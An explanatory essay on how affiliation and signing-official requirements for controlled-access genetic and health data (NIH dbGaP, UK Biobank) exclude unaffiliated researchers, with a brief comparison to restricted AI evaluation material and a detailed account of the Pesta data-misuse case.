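# Institutional affiliation requirements for restricted research data and the researchers they exclude

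## What an institution is asked to vouch for

Some research data are open to anyone. Other data contain details of people's genes, illnesses or earnings that could hurt those people if they got out, so the organisations that hold such data release them only after someone has reviewed and approved a request to use them. Data released this way are called controlled-access data. Many holders also require the request to come through an institution, such as a university, hospital or company, which signs for the researcher's work.

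This excludes anyone who does research without an institution able and willing to sign, which can include retired professors and freelance statisticians. The term "unaffiliated researcher" covers both, however skilled they are.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds much of the country's medical research, applies the rule to human genetic data. It takes requests through the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which links people's genetic data to their traits and health. A signing official, who can legally bind the institution, must approve an outside researcher's request before NIH reviews it. NIH (2025) has since set common standards for controlled-access repositories that it runs or funds and where federal employees decide on requests. The access rules took effect in November 2025 and the security rules in February 2026. The reasons for them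 included privacy and national security, as NIH wants to keep Americans' health data away from foreign adversaries.

### Download and data enclave

One of the two ways a holder can let an approved researcher use data is to provide a copy to download, which the researcher analyses on computers other than the holder's, usually the institution's. This is the traditional route at dbGaP, where the researcher assembles a package of files, downloads it and decrypts it. NIH then depends on promises that the recipients will keep the copy secure, share it with nobody outside the approved request and destroy it at the end.

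A data enclave, known in Britain as a "trusted research environment", is a secure computing environment where approved users analyse data they cannot take away. They can take out results, such as a table of averages, but somebody has to check the files first, because a file labelled "results" can contain the original records.

UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, has used both methods, and a report by its oversight committee describes what went wrong with each (UK Biobank, 2026). From 2012 it let approved researchers download de-identified data, without names, addresses or other direct identifiers. In 2020 it opened a cloud platform, at first for whole-genome sequences, which were too big to download, and in mid-2024 it made the platform the default for nearly all its data. Researchers could still export their results, and nobody screened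 the exported files. In April 2026 UK Biobank learned that someone had listed participants' records for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace, and it then found two more listings. It believes that people using the accounts of approved projects had exported the records from the platform, and that nobody bought them. It closed the platform until it could set up a check on exports. It had earlier estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff.

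So the platform was an enclave under its rules but only partly one in practice. Before the change, about 1,500 institutions had permission to download data, and about 700 institutions whose contracts had run out had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies. They may have done so, but UK Biobank could not tell whether these hundreds of institutions had kept their signed promises.

Downloading restricted data requires secure computers and someone who will still be accountable for the copy years later. In an enclave, the data holder supplies the computers and keeps the data. Even so, UK Biobank requires every researcher on its platform to be affiliated with a recognised research organisation, so moving to an enclave does not by itself give unaffiliated researchers access.

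### One request from start to finish

Suppose a geneticist at a university wants dbGaP data on heart disease. dbGaP's instructions require her to log in through eRA Commons, NIH's online system for managing grants. Her university must already have registered her there as a principal investigator, the researcher in charge of a project, so it is involved before anyone signs anything.

She then writes a research use statement of at most 2,000 characters, giving her objectives, study design and analysis plan, and a shorter summary for the public. She names her collaborators, as well as a senior IT official at the university and the signing official. She picks her datasets, which dbGaP divides by what participants consented to. One group may have agreed to any health research, another only to research on a particular disease. She confirms that her project fits the limits on each group's data,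 ticks two boxes that count as her signature, and submits.

The request goes first to the signing official, who usually works in the university office that handles research grants. A large university can make this step routine. Virginia Tech's *Accessing NIH Controlled-Access Datasets* gives researchers the official's name to enter on the form and ready-made wording about data security. But under the data use agreement, the contract that sets what a recipient may do with the data, NIH takes the official's approval as an assurance that the university has followed the relevant laws and its own policies, including ethics review where the study calls for it, and that other departments with a stake, such as IT, have reviewed the parts that concern them.

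A data access committee then approves or rejects the request for the dataset, comparing the proposed research with the limits set by participants' consent. NCBI's *GaP FAQ Archive* (2009), kept by the NIH centre that runs dbGaP, gives an average review time of two weeks, an estimate dated 2017. The usual reason for rejection is a mismatch between the project and the consent. The committee mainly assesses the project and relies on the university to vouch for the researcher's standing.

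If the committee approves, the geneticist can download the data and use them for a year. After that she must renew the project or close it, and as part of closing it the signing official confirms that the university has destroyed the data. If she changes jobs, she has to close the project before she leaves and apply again through her new employer, because, according to dbGaP, the signing official and the IT director are "ultimately responsible" for enforcing proper use and security.

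### Five jobs behind one signature

A data holder that requires an institution's signature asks the institution to do five things: confirm who the researcher is, vouch for her competence, provide secure computers, accept legal responsibility, and discipline her if something goes wrong. These jobs are usually assigned together because a university can do all of them, but they are separate, and institutions do some better than others.

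Identity is the simplest thing an institution vouches for. A committee that receives a request online cannot see who typed it. NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) requires the signing official to attest that the researcher belongs to the institution, and repositories must reject requests from addresses such as Gmail. As an interim check, a repository may confirm that the researcher and the official both use the institution's email domain. NIH eventually wants repositories to verify identity through NIH's own login service, to a higher federal standard. Neither check establishes who is actually using an account. According to the researchers in charge of two of the projects behind the Xianyu listings, the exporter was not registered on the project and had used a registered colleague's account.

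Institutions vouch for a researcher's competence only in a limited sense. The institution certifies to NIH that the researcher is in good standing, with no known sanctions, and is eligible to conduct independent research. It does not certify that she knows how to handle the particular dataset or how to publish a table without exposing someone in it. UK Biobank relies less on the institution. It runs its own background checks on applicants and requires them to complete training before they use the platform.

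The third job, securing computers, matters most when researchers download data. The IT official named on a dbGaP request is supposed to have the authority to make everyone on the project follow NIH's security rules. Virginia Tech, for instance, allows only university-managed devices, not personal laptops, on the systems where its researchers work with these data. An independent researcher could buy a good machine and configure it well, but would have no separate IT official to vouch for it.

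The institution's legal responsibility under the NIH data use agreement is limited. The researcher, the institution and NIH are all parties to the agreement, so NIH can hold an organisation to its terms as well as an individual. That organisation is likely to have money, a fixed address and reasons to want access again. The institution and the researcher must report a breach within 24 hours, and a detailed written account is due within three business days of that report. But no party agrees to cover another's losses, and each is liable for what follows from its own activities. An employer may still be liable for its staff under ordinary law.

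A data holder can cut off a researcher's access, which is the penalty NIH's *Genomic Data User Code of Conduct* sets for breaking its terms. An employer can also search an office, take back a laptop, open a misconduct case or dismiss someone. It has a motive to act because the data holder can punish the whole institution. NIH's standard terms allow the agency to suspend an institution's access to all NIH controlled-access datasets, which could stop the work of laboratories that had no part in the breach. After the Xianyu listings, UK Biobank's *A message to our participants* announced the suspension of three institutions along with the individuals involved. The threat of suspension had not prevented the exports, though it may have prevented breaches elsewhere that nobody can count.

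Someone other than an institution could do each of these jobs. For example, a retired epidemiologist who worked with health records for thirty years might want to check a published result. An identity service could check her passport. The data holder could train and test her, and let her work in an enclave so that the security of her own laptop would matter much less. She could sign the contract herself, perhaps backed by an insurer, and the holder could suspend or sue her if she broke it.

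These substitutes are not equally good. A passport check may well prove identity better than an email address does, and an enclave with a working output check should protect data better than most office networks. The substitutes for the last two jobs are weaker, because she probably has less money than a university and has no employer to investigate her. How much this matters depends on the harm the data could do and how far the enclave limits that harm.

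### Affiliation, employment, accreditation and legal personality

Rules about institutions often run together four things that a person can have separately.

Affiliation is any formal tie to an institution, such as employment, an appointment or enrolment as a student, and data holders differ on which ties count. A visiting fellow who has a university email address but isn't on the payroll could pass an email check and still fail NIH's rule, which requires a permanent employee of some seniority. UK Biobank requires only that the individual be "affiliated" with a recognised research organisation, so the same fellow might get access there if the organisation had passed UK Biobank's checks and would sign the contract.

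An accrediting body approves an individual after examining her qualifications or training, and in principle that approval can outlast a job. At dbGaP, by contrast, a scientist who changes universities has to apply again for data she was already using. An accredited person may still have no secure computer and no employer to take responsibility for her.

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, and therefore to make contracts and sue. Companies, universities and individual people have it. An informal group of researchers generally does not, so it cannot sign a contract as a group.

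A researcher who forms a one-person company creates a legal person that can enter into a data use agreement, but she is the only one who can sign for it. NIH does not let anyone fill two roles on the same request, so she cannot be her own signing official, and forming the company is not enough to get her access. The rule makes sense if the signature is meant to show that a second person, with something to lose, has looked at the request.

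### Restricted evaluation material

A similar question arises with tests of artificial intelligence. AI developers, government institutes and outside testers run evaluations to find out what a system can do and how it behaves. Restricted evaluation material means test questions, transcripts, results or model access that the holder withholds because they could help someone cause harm. Examples include questions that test whether a model can help build a biological weapon and, more dangerously, transcripts in which the model gives useful answers. Outside researchers need this material to check what a developer claims about its own system.

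Holders might copy the rules for genetic data because they are easy to adopt. Universities already have signing officials, template contracts and staff who know the procedure. A small evaluation team that cannot vet hundreds of strangers could ask for an institution's signature and leave the vetting to the institution.

The fit is imperfect. A dbGaP committee judges a project against the participants' consent, but dangerous test results often involve no participants, so a committee reviewing them would need another standard. An enclave may also protect them less well, because a researcher could memorise a short set of dangerous instructions, which nobody could do with half a million genomes. Model access is easier to control in one respect, because the developer can run the model on its own machines, log each query and cut a user off.

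For both genetic data and AI evaluations, there are four views on what to do about researchers without an institution. The first is that an institution must answer for the data, because only an institution has the necessary money, staff and authority over the researcher. The second is that researchers should be accredited individually, as they are in Britain for some official data under the Digital Economy Act 2017. The third is that a committee should judge the project on its merits, whoever employs the applicant. The fourth is that an institution should still have to sign, but that a host institution could do so and take responsibility for a researcher it does not ordinarily employ.

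## The NIH rule and who fails it

NIH set out its current rule in its September 2025 guidebook. Anyone requesting controlled-access data must be a permanent employee of their institution, at a level equivalent to a professor or senior researcher. They must directly oversee laboratory staff and trainees, and be responsible for the project's compliance with the data use agreement and the institution's own policies. The email check and the limit of one role per person also apply.

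The signing official attests that the researcher meets these conditions, so NIH relies on the institution's word for most of them. The repository has to authenticate both the researcher and the official again at each yearly renewal.

Colleagues at the same institution go on the same request. A collaborator at another institution can file a separate request with an identical title and research description, or she and her institution's signing official can both sign the first request. dbGaP's older system allowed only the separate request. In a statement for the White House budget office, NIH (2026) describes a new dbGaP system that also allows the joint signature. Both options require the outside collaborator to have an institution, so an eligible professor can't add a freelance statistician to the project as an outside partner.

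NIH's documents give different starting dates for the rules. *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repository Security and Operational Standards* (Jacobs, 2026), slides from an NIH training session in April, gives 27 January 2026 rather than November 2025 for the access rules, and 1 April rather than February for the security rules. NIH may have allowed repositories more time. Both sets of rules now apply on either timetable.

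The rules also apply well beyond dbGaP. NIH staff identified more than 40 NIH-supported repositories for which an NIH body reviewed access requests, and according to Jacobs, differences between their access processes were one reason for the reform. Some repositories that hold no genetic data have since moved their requests to dbGaP's system. Someone whom dbGaP would turn away therefore has fewer alternatives within NIH.

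### Two people are not enough

Each person can hold only one role, so a dbGaP request takes at least three people: a requester, a signing official and an IT director. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, updated in March 2026, lists "personnel errors" among the most common reasons for rejection. Its examples include investigators who named themselves as signing official or IT director.

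Two epidemiologists who leave their university posts and found a research nonprofit could not get the data on their own. One would apply and the other, as director, would sign for the organisation, which leaves nobody to be the IT director. The request would fail even if both founders had decades of experience with patient records and one knew more about computer security than many university IT managers.

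The founders could try to bring in an IT director. The requester must be a permanent employee, but dbGaP's description of the IT director does not mention permanent employment. NIH does want the IT director to use the organisation's email address. A part-time security consultant with an address at the nonprofit might fit the description, if the founders gave him real authority over their computers. It is uncertain whether NIH would accept him, and it may examine this kind of organisation more closely. The *Quick Guide* (2020) from Medicines Discovery Catapult, a British drug-research centre, warns that new or small organisations might have to supply extra documents, such as a CV and an IT security plan.

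Even a third person may not be enough. The requester must oversee laboratory staff and trainees, and in a nonprofit of three her only colleagues are the director who signs for her and the person who runs the computers. On a strict reading she oversees nobody and so does not qualify. NIH's page for applicants says that a senior researcher's responsibilities "may include" oversight, but then lists direct oversight of staff as a condition. FaceBase's *Access Standards Required Credentials for Controlled Access* (2026), which covers one repository, applies the oversight condition only where it is relevant but keeps the limit of one role per person. A nonprofit therefore needs at least three people, and a cautious applicant would want a fourth.

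The guidebook does not require the three to be independent of one another. A founder whose husband can sign for the organisation and whose brother actually runs its computers could meet the condition about roles, but the two epidemiologists could not.

### A postdoc and a retired professor

A postdoctoral researcher, or postdoc, has finished a doctorate and works at a university, usually for a few years, before looking for a permanent post. Postdocs have a university email address, a signing official and an IT department, but NIH lists them, along with graduate students, among the people who may not submit a request.

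A postdoc can use the data if an eligible person oversees the project. That is probably enough for most postdocs, since they work in a professor's laboratory anyway. The rule restricts her when the professor isn't interested in her idea, or when she wants to recheck a result the professor published. The request is in the professor's name, and the professor is responsible for it. If the postdoc moves to another university, the project stays at the old one.

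The rule excludes people by rank as well as by affiliation. A postdoc has a university that could sign for her and might be glad to, but NIH will not accept its signature for someone at her level.

A retired professor is senior enough and may still have a university email address, but, like the visiting fellow, she is not an employee, even if she holds an honorary title.

NIH does not define "permanent" in the guidebook's glossary. It accepts professors outside the tenure track, many of whom work on fixed contracts, so the word can hardly mean a job for life. Since the signing official attests that a post is permanent, each university probably decides for itself what qualifies. A generous university might rehire the retired professor part-time and call the post permanent, while a stricter one would refuse to attest for a research scientist whose salary depends on a three-year grant.

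NIH's All of Us Research Program, which collects health records and DNA from volunteers across the United States, has worked differently. An institution signed one agreement that covered all its researchers, and each researcher then proved her identity, took training and analysed the data inside a cloud enclave. A postdoc at a university that had signed could register in her own name. This removes the rank condition and the need for an official's signature on each project. Researchers still need an institutional affiliation, so the arrangement helps the postdoc much more than the retired professor or the freelance statistician.

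### The security standard and its price

Since 25 January 2025, researchers who want human genomic data from NIH's controlled-access repositories have had to attest that the systems they use meet the NIST SP 800-171 standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, wrote it for universities and businesses that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. The same standard began to apply to users of all the repositories on NIH's list on 25 February 2026, according to *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repositories (CADRs)*, a notice from the University of North Dakota to its researchers.

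CASC's *NIST SP 800-171* (2025), a guide from an association of university computing centres, lists 110 requirements in 14 groups for the second revision of the standard. They include rules on who can log in, encryption, monitoring and what to do after a breach. The third revision has 97 requirements in 17 groups. NIH formally asks for the third but accepts the second.

An institution first identifies which of its computers, people and buildings will be involved in handling the data. It then writes a security plan explaining how it meets each requirement, and for any it doesn't yet meet, it lists how and by what date it will. CASC believes that in most organisations no single person or unit can manage all the groups of requirements, which is discouraging for a nonprofit with two or three people.

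NIH is fairly lenient about security gaps. Applicants for data from the ABCD Study, a large study of adolescent brain development, must accept its *NIST Attestation Language* (2026), under which an institution with a plan for its remaining security risks counts as compliant. NIH accepts the institution's own statement without asking for an outside audit. A small organisation could therefore qualify before it had met every requirement, as long as its plan was honest and included dates.

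Universities can be stricter than NIH. The University of California San Diego's *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests* tells researchers that the university's signing office cannot approve a request until their IT environment complies, and that they may wish to hold back the form until then. COGR, an association of research universities, reported in its *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) that it had asked NIH to postpone the January 2025 date, but NIH kept it.

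The best documented cost for a small organisation is $37,196 over three years. This figure covers a self-assessment, and CASC takes it from the US government's estimates for a certification programme for defence contractors. The estimate rises to $104,670 with an outside assessor, which NIH doesn't require. Neither figure includes new hardware or software.

Spread over three years, the cheaper assessment costs about $12,400 a year. A group whose only income is a grant of $100,000 a year would spend about an eighth of it on the assessment, before buying any secure computers. A large university pays more in total for its assessment ($48,827 on the same estimates), but it can spread the cost over hundreds of projects.

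Real spending may be lower. CASC also cites a COGR survey in which members with research budgets under $100 million spent $12,500 on IT and $7,400 on preparation and training. But these members are universities with IT departments, and they often have secure systems for medical records that they can adapt, as more than half of CASC's members did. A nonprofit that starts from nothing has no such system, so neither figure fits it well.

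Institutions can instead rent a secure environment from a cloud company, and some subscribe to one that another institution runs. Renting from a cloud company is quick to set up, but the company meets only some of the requirements, and the customer must meet the rest. It can also be expensive for genetics, which needs heavy computing. CASC cites several studies that put the cloud at three to eight times the cost of running the machines on site.

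Unlike the rule about roles, the security standard does not exclude anyone outright. A small group with money and patience can meet it, or at least write a credible plan for meeting it.

### Applicants outside the United States

Foreign institutions can apply to dbGaP, and many have registered in eRA Commons. A professor at one of these can follow much the same steps as an American professor. If an institution has never dealt with NIH, someone there with legal authority has to register it first.

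Medicines Discovery Catapult described what a British company had to do in 2020 to open an eRA Commons account. The company requested a NATO supplier code and a nine-digit business identifier (a DUNS number), allowing five working days for each. It could then register in the System for Award Management (SAM), the US government's list of organisations it does business with, which took seven to ten business days on average. Registration on Grants.gov took another day, and only after that could the signing official open the eRA Commons account. Done in sequence, the steps took about four working weeks, and SAM could reject the registration if the company's name or address differed between two systems.

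Some of this is out of date. In April 2022 the US government replaced the DUNS number with an identifier that SAM issues, though dbGaP's help pages still mention the old one. It is also unclear how many of the remaining steps apply to an organisation that wants data but no grant, because Medicines Discovery Catapult was describing the requirements for submitting an application to NIH. The registrations are a nuisance for a large foreign university with a grants office, but they might take up much of a month for the director of a small charity.

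NIH's one allowance on security lets users outside the United States who cannot follow the NIST standard use ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, international standards that many foreign organisations already know. These users must still reach a comparable level of protection and presumably pay for it.

In April 2025 NIH prohibited institutions located in "countries of concern" from using its controlled-access data. The term comes from a Justice Department rule on Americans' sensitive data, which as issued in January 2025 listed China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. A professor at a large Chinese university could not get the data even if she met every other condition, with a permanent job, a staff, a signing official, an IT director and a first-rate security system.

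This ban reflects a fear that a foreign government could obtain data through an institution on its territory, however reliable the researcher is. The other conditions instead concern whether somebody reliable will take responsibility for the data.

### How the criteria changed

The first rules gave institutions more discretion. In 2009 dbGaP required outside researchers to be registered in eRA Commons as principal investigators but specified no rank. It advised anyone else who logged in to ask a supervisor to apply. Since institutions decide whom to register as principal investigators, a university could perhaps have registered a postdoc it thought ready for independent work and signed for her.

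NIH built its data access process on its system for research grants. The investigator and the signing official co-signed a federal grant form, using the same accounts they used to apply for grants. NIH grants go mostly to institutions, so a system built on grant accounts would have required an institution from the start, regardless of any concerns about data security.

NIH's *Model Data Use Certification Agreement* (2012) still relied on the institution to certify that the researcher was eligible to do independent research. A careful individual could have met most of the security terms at home: locked doors, a firewall, up-to-date antivirus software, strong passwords and encryption for anything portable. But the terms also called for auditing software, and the request had to include the IT director or a deputy.

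By 2020 NIH had its own definition of an investigator, which Medicines Discovery Catapult described to British applicants as a permanent employee at the level of a tenure-track professor or a senior scientist with responsibility for a laboratory. The 2025 guidebook relaxed this a little by naming professors outside the tenure track as eligible. It also made it standard across NIH's repositories to reject personal email addresses and limit each person to one role.

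In June 2026, dbGaP's login page still had the older wording about tenure-track professors. An eligible researcher who read only that page might well decide not to apply.

Over these years, the decision about who counts as an independent researcher moved from the institution to NIH. Institutions now have less freedom to support an unusual applicant than they did in 2009. Security rules changed even more, growing from a page of sensible precautions to about a hundred documented requirements.

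### The draft policy of December 2025

In December 2025, NIH published a draft Controlled-Access Data Policy that would determine which data must be available only by request (NIH, 2025). It would cover all NIH-supported research that generates human data and list eleven types that researchers must protect, including genetic data, personal health data, individual results from clinical trials and images of the face or head. Researchers could share these openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if a law or international agreement allowed it. Researchers would not have to withdraw data they had already shared.

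For someone without an institution, the obvious effect would be less new data that is open to everyone. Brain scans, for example, would be affected, since many show the head.

The draft is less strict than the guidebook about who may apply. A repository outside NIH's own list would have to review requests in advance, authenticate the requester's identity, restrict sharing with countries of concern and use a security standard such as NIST's. These minimum conditions do not include employment, rank or a signing official. A university or charity could apparently comply by running a repository that checked a retired professor's passport and her project, then let her work in an enclave. The university or charity would have to choose to do this and pay for the checks itself.

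NIH took comments until 18 March 2026. It is not clear whether it has since adopted the policy, or with what changes.

NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) contains 142 responses. The first is from Lucina Uddin, an investigator at the University of California Los Angeles, who argued that scientists in "lower-resourced settings" cannot readily meet the NIST requirements and that the rule "effectively prevents data sharing". Susan Tapert, a psychiatry professor at UC San Diego who helps lead the ABCD Study, supported protecting participants but objected to requiring every institution to comply fully with the NIST standard. She wrote that the standard was designed for government information that could affect national security, and that most NIH data have already had direct identifiers removed.

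Both work at large universities, so they are describing the difficulties of small organisations from outside. Universities, scientific societies, hospitals and data repositories also make up much of the list of respondents, along with a few small companies and patient groups. Many individuals are listed by name only, and 17 entries have no name, so the list does not show how many respondents do research without an institution.

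### How many apply

In its statement for the budget office, NIH estimated, based on a two-year average, that 1,123 investigators file 4,430 data access requests a year. It gave no approval rate and no breakdown by country or type of institution.

NIH also stated that collecting this information "does not have a differential effect on small businesses". That is true of the form itself, which NIH estimates takes any investigator about 45 minutes and any signing official about 30. In its March notice, NIH (2026) also said that respondents bear no costs other than their time. But these estimates leave out the security assessment that a small organisation may have to pay for first, and the third person it may have to find.

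NIH's estimate of the total time spent on all these forms, including those for submitting data, fell from 158,776 hours a year to 9,783. NIH attributes the fall to fewer applicants, each making about four requests a year instead of the ten it had previously assumed. It is unclear from the totals alone whether the new security standard and the ban on countries of concern put people off or the earlier estimate was far too high.

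dbGaP publishes the names, institutions and research statements for approved requests, so someone could work out part of the missing breakdown by sorting the requests by country and size of institution. If almost none came from organisations with fewer than ten staff, that would suggest the rule matters in practice, though it might also mean that such organisations seldom want the data.

Such a count would still miss people who never apply. The postdoc cannot submit a request, so she would not be counted as a rejection. A professor whose signing office tells her to wait for a compliant computer system may never submit one. The two epidemiologists might read the conditions and choose another project. NIH invited comments on its request forms in July 2025 and received none, which could mean that nobody objected or that the people with most reason to object had no dealings with dbGaP. Finding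 them would require a survey asking researchers outside institutions which data they had wanted and at what point they gave up.

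## The case that an institution must answer for the data

The argument for turning away people without an institution starts with NIH's limited control over data after a download. Once a researcher has decrypted a dataset on her own computer, NIH can close her account, but it can't delete the file or find out how many copies she has made. NIH requires its repositories to log every download and keep the logs for 30 months, so it can prove that she took the data on a particular day, but it can't trace them after that.

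Once NIH has released data, they are safe only if the people who have them behave well, and the main thing NIH can do to encourage that is punish misuse. A university has a lot to lose because it owns property, will probably still exist in thirty years, and has other researchers who will keep wanting NIH's data and grants. A researcher on her own may have few savings and may need only one dataset, so once she has it, a ban on future requests would not deter her.

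NIH's committee knows the researcher only from a form, while her university can investigate and discipline her as her employer. The university might prefer to protect her, but the threat of suspension gives it a reason to use those powers.

NIH made a more practical case in December 2018, after auditors from the Office of Inspector General at its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), asked for tighter controls on foreign users of its genomic data. The auditors' report, *Opportunities Exist for the National Institutes of Health to Strengthen Controls* (2019), includes NIH's reply. NIH wrote that it did not apply its policies directly to different types of investigators because this would be "inefficient and burdensome", difficult to monitor and enforce, and inconsistent in practice. It already relied on institutions to sign for grants and contracts, and it handled data the same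 way. A committee that had to check the computers of more than a thousand investigators a year would need more staff.

This argument requires only that the institution has something to lose and enough power over the researcher to protect it. It does not assume that professors are more honest than freelancers or that signing officials understand genetics. The argument is much weaker for an enclave, because the data holder can watch what the researcher does with the data.

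### NIH's sanctions

NIH requires a notice within 24 hours and then a written report within three business days. These deadlines apply to leaks and thefts, and also to any breach of NIH's terms, such as using data for a project it never approved. In the report, the institution or the researcher must explain how they will prevent another incident, and by what dates. They must later document that they carried out the plan, and they must help NIH, or anyone it appoints, to investigate.

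NIH can end the project at once and suspend or revoke access for the researcher or the whole institution. It can also ask a court for an injunction, which orders someone to do something, such as delete a copy of the data, or to stop doing something. The termination clause in the model agreement that NIH used in October 2015 did not mention injunctions, though a court could perhaps have granted one under general law.

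If NIH let a retired epidemiologist download data on her own signature, she could send the notice and the report as easily as a university could. But the 24 hours start when somebody identifies the incident. At a university, a student or an IT manager might notice a problem and report it, whereas a person working alone would have to report herself. She would be unlikely to report a deliberate leak and might never notice an accidental one.

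A suspension would hurt the epidemiologist if she wanted more NIH data, and a geneticist early in her career might fear one as much as any university does. For an institution, the strength of the threat depends on how many projects it has. A university with fifty projects on NIH data could lose all fifty, while a nonprofit with one project would lose no more than the epidemiologist would. The argument from deterrence therefore supports requiring a large institution, but NIH's rule also admits small ones that can fill the required roles.

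An injunction would work about as well against an individual researcher as against a university, provided she lived in the United States. A judge can fine or jail a person who disobeys an injunction, and that threat would frighten her even if she weren't rich.

Injunctions are much less certain to work abroad. When the Inspector General's auditors asked whether NIH's agreements were binding in foreign courts, NIH officials replied that, to their knowledge, nobody had ever used one in a foreign court against an investigator who misused data. The auditors concluded that it was unclear whether NIH could enforce the agreements abroad. At the time, NIH had approved access for Shenzhen BGI Technology Company, a Chinese genomics firm. NIH could have suspended the firm's access, but an American judge's order might have had little effect in Shenzhen. A foreign university that depends on NIH data still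 has a reason to comply, as does a foreign individual who wants more data, though to a lesser degree.

These sanctions are weakest against someone who gets a copy from an approved researcher. That person has no access for NIH to suspend. They also have no contract with NIH, so it is uncertain whether a court would order them to delete the data.

### A professor and his collaborators

This is roughly what happened with two NIH studies of American children. In March 2018 Bryan Pesta, a tenured business professor at Cleveland State University, a public university in Ohio, met John Fuerst, a graduate student from North Carolina. They discussed a study of race and IQ and how to get the data for it. *Pesta v. Cleveland State University* (White, 2025), a federal appeals court's opinion on a lawsuit Pesta later brought, gives the fullest account of these events.

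*Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), published in the New York Times, describes emails that came to light in the lawsuit. In one from that March, Fuerst told Pesta that focusing on differences between the sexes would be "a sneaky way" to get data they could also use to study race. Another collaborator, the Danish blogger Emil Kirkegaard, suggested that with other datasets they could "mask the nature of the study with usual medical terms".

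Pesta sent NIH three requests that year for data on nearly 10,000 young people from the Philadelphia area. In April he proposed to study sex differences in cognitive ability, and in July he proposed to study ancestry and mental illness. In September he proposed to compare methods of building polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, and to test how well the scores worked in different ethnic groups. He mentioned intelligence and ancestry in the September request but presented the project as a test of methods, and White found that Pesta had failed to notify NIH in that request of the research he went on to publish.

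He had been much more open with his employer than with NIH. Eight days before the September request, he asked Cleveland State for a paid sabbatical to study why some people, and groups of people, are smarter than others, using estimates of their ancestry. The university approved it. A careful official who compared the two descriptions of the project might have asked questions, but nothing in White's account suggests that anyone compared them.

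Pesta had told the university that he would analyse the data on a laptop it had issued to him, but he and Fuerst used a computer in Pesta's home. Without NIH's permission, Pesta also uploaded the children's genetic data to a server in the Netherlands that predicts skin, hair and eye colour. He later called this an oversight. In August 2019 Pesta, Fuerst, Kirkegaard and Jordan Lasker published a paper that offered genetics as a partial explanation for differences in average intelligence between racial groups. Mainstream geneticists have rejected the group's work as biased and unscientific.

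Fuerst seems to have got access as Pesta's research assistant. Pesta told NIH that the agency had said Fuerst didn't need his own application because of that role. NIH's 2015 model agreement let trainees, employees and contractors use data under an approved researcher's direct oversight, but scientific collaborators at other institutions had to apply separately. NIH and the university had approved one professor and then relied on him to supervise everyone else.

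### How he obtained the ABCD data

In September 2019, scientists at other universities wrote to Cleveland State to complain about the paper, and one group warned that Pesta might have uploaded data to a foreign website. NIH ordered him to stop work on the Philadelphia data and began an investigation. The university decided to wait for the result, while its officials kept certifying that he complied with NIH's rules. In December he asked to renew his third request, and both the university and NIH approved the renewal. White considered the officials negligent at most.

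About a year after the order to stop work, with the investigation still open, NIH approved Pesta's request for data from the ABCD Study, which has followed more than 11,000 children with brain scans, clinical tests and DNA samples. Cleveland State was still certifying his compliance for requests in 2020, perhaps including this one. NIH did not answer when McIntire asked why it had approved the request. An institution's signature can't explain this failure, because NIH already had the warning in its own files.

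NIH finished its twenty-month investigation in May 2021. It found that Pesta had done research outside the purposes in his second request, uploaded data to an unapproved service and failed to report the 2019 paper when he renewed. It barred him for three years from requesting data or using them under someone else's request. According to WYSU's *Fired Cleveland State professor files suit* (2023), the university called this the most serious and longest such ban in NIH's history. NIH also told the university to make sure the data were destroyed and to explain how it trained its staff. When Pesta appealed, NIH upheld its findings and added that Fuerst apparently had the data and refused to destroy them.

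These findings all concerned the Philadelphia data. How the ABCD data spread is less well documented. *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*, by the scientists who run the ABCD Study, says that Pesta gave NIH misleading information to get the data and then shared them with an unauthorised person, who later posted material based on them online. Pesta denies misleading NIH. He told the university's investigators that he had destroyed the data he held, but he could not be sure whether Fuerst had copied anything from the computer in his home.

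McIntire counted at least 16 papers that the group produced with the ABCD data. Fuerst's co-authors included a professor at a Russian state university and a freelance researcher in China, neither of whom was eligible for access. It is unclear whether these two ever held the children's records or only saw Fuerst's results. The ABCD scientists object that Pesta himself published no articles using their data. But McIntire attributed the papers to the group, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

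The records contained no names or addresses, and the ABCD scientists maintain that nobody breached the participants' confidentiality. But several of the children's families told McIntire that they would never have taken part had they known how the group would use the data. An enclave would have made it much harder for Fuerst to keep a copy, but it might not have stopped the papers, because a table of average test scores by ethnic group could pass a check designed to protect individuals' privacy.

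### What the university could do

Once NIH had reported its findings, Cleveland State moved faster. In June 2021 it reprimanded Pesta and required him to destroy the data that he and Fuerst had. In July it appointed a committee of three, which interviewed him twice and questioned the scientists who had complained. The committee faulted him for some of the same things NIH had. It also objected that a foundation he and Fuerst ran had paid for a computer and some of Fuerst's expenses without the university's approval.

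The provost recommended dismissal. A second committee, which included members of Pesta's union, agreed unanimously, and the university fired him in February 2022. He sued, claiming that it had punished him for his paper. A district court ruled against him, and the appeals court upheld that ruling in November 2025. White acknowledged one or two procedural shortcomings in the university's investigation, including its apparent failure to pass Pesta's questions on to witnesses, but concluded that Pesta had not shown that the university fired him because of the paper's content.

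Pesta's case is the best evidence for the accountability argument. NIH could bar him from its data for three years, but only Cleveland State could fire him, and he had worked there since 1998. The university also acted partly to protect its relationship with NIH, as the argument predicts. The second committee warned that his use of the data could seriously affect future dealings between the two institutions. An employer with no stake in NIH's goodwill might have only given him a warning.

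But 22 months passed between the scientists' letters and the appointment of the first committee, and in that time Pesta obtained a second, larger set of children's data. The university also could not get the data back. It had no authority over Fuerst, who declined to be interviewed. In 2024 he and his colleagues published a book that mentions the ABCD Study about 200 times.

Defenders of the rule can point out that Fuerst and Kirkegaard couldn't get the data directly and had to find a professor willing to apply. This obstacle is real and may have stopped other groups that nobody has heard of. Still, they needed only one professor, Pesta, and his position made a misleading request look respectable. Others prepared to deceive NIH can look for someone like him or invent an affiliation. An honest freelance statistician will do neither, so the rule may exclude her more reliably than it excludes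 them.

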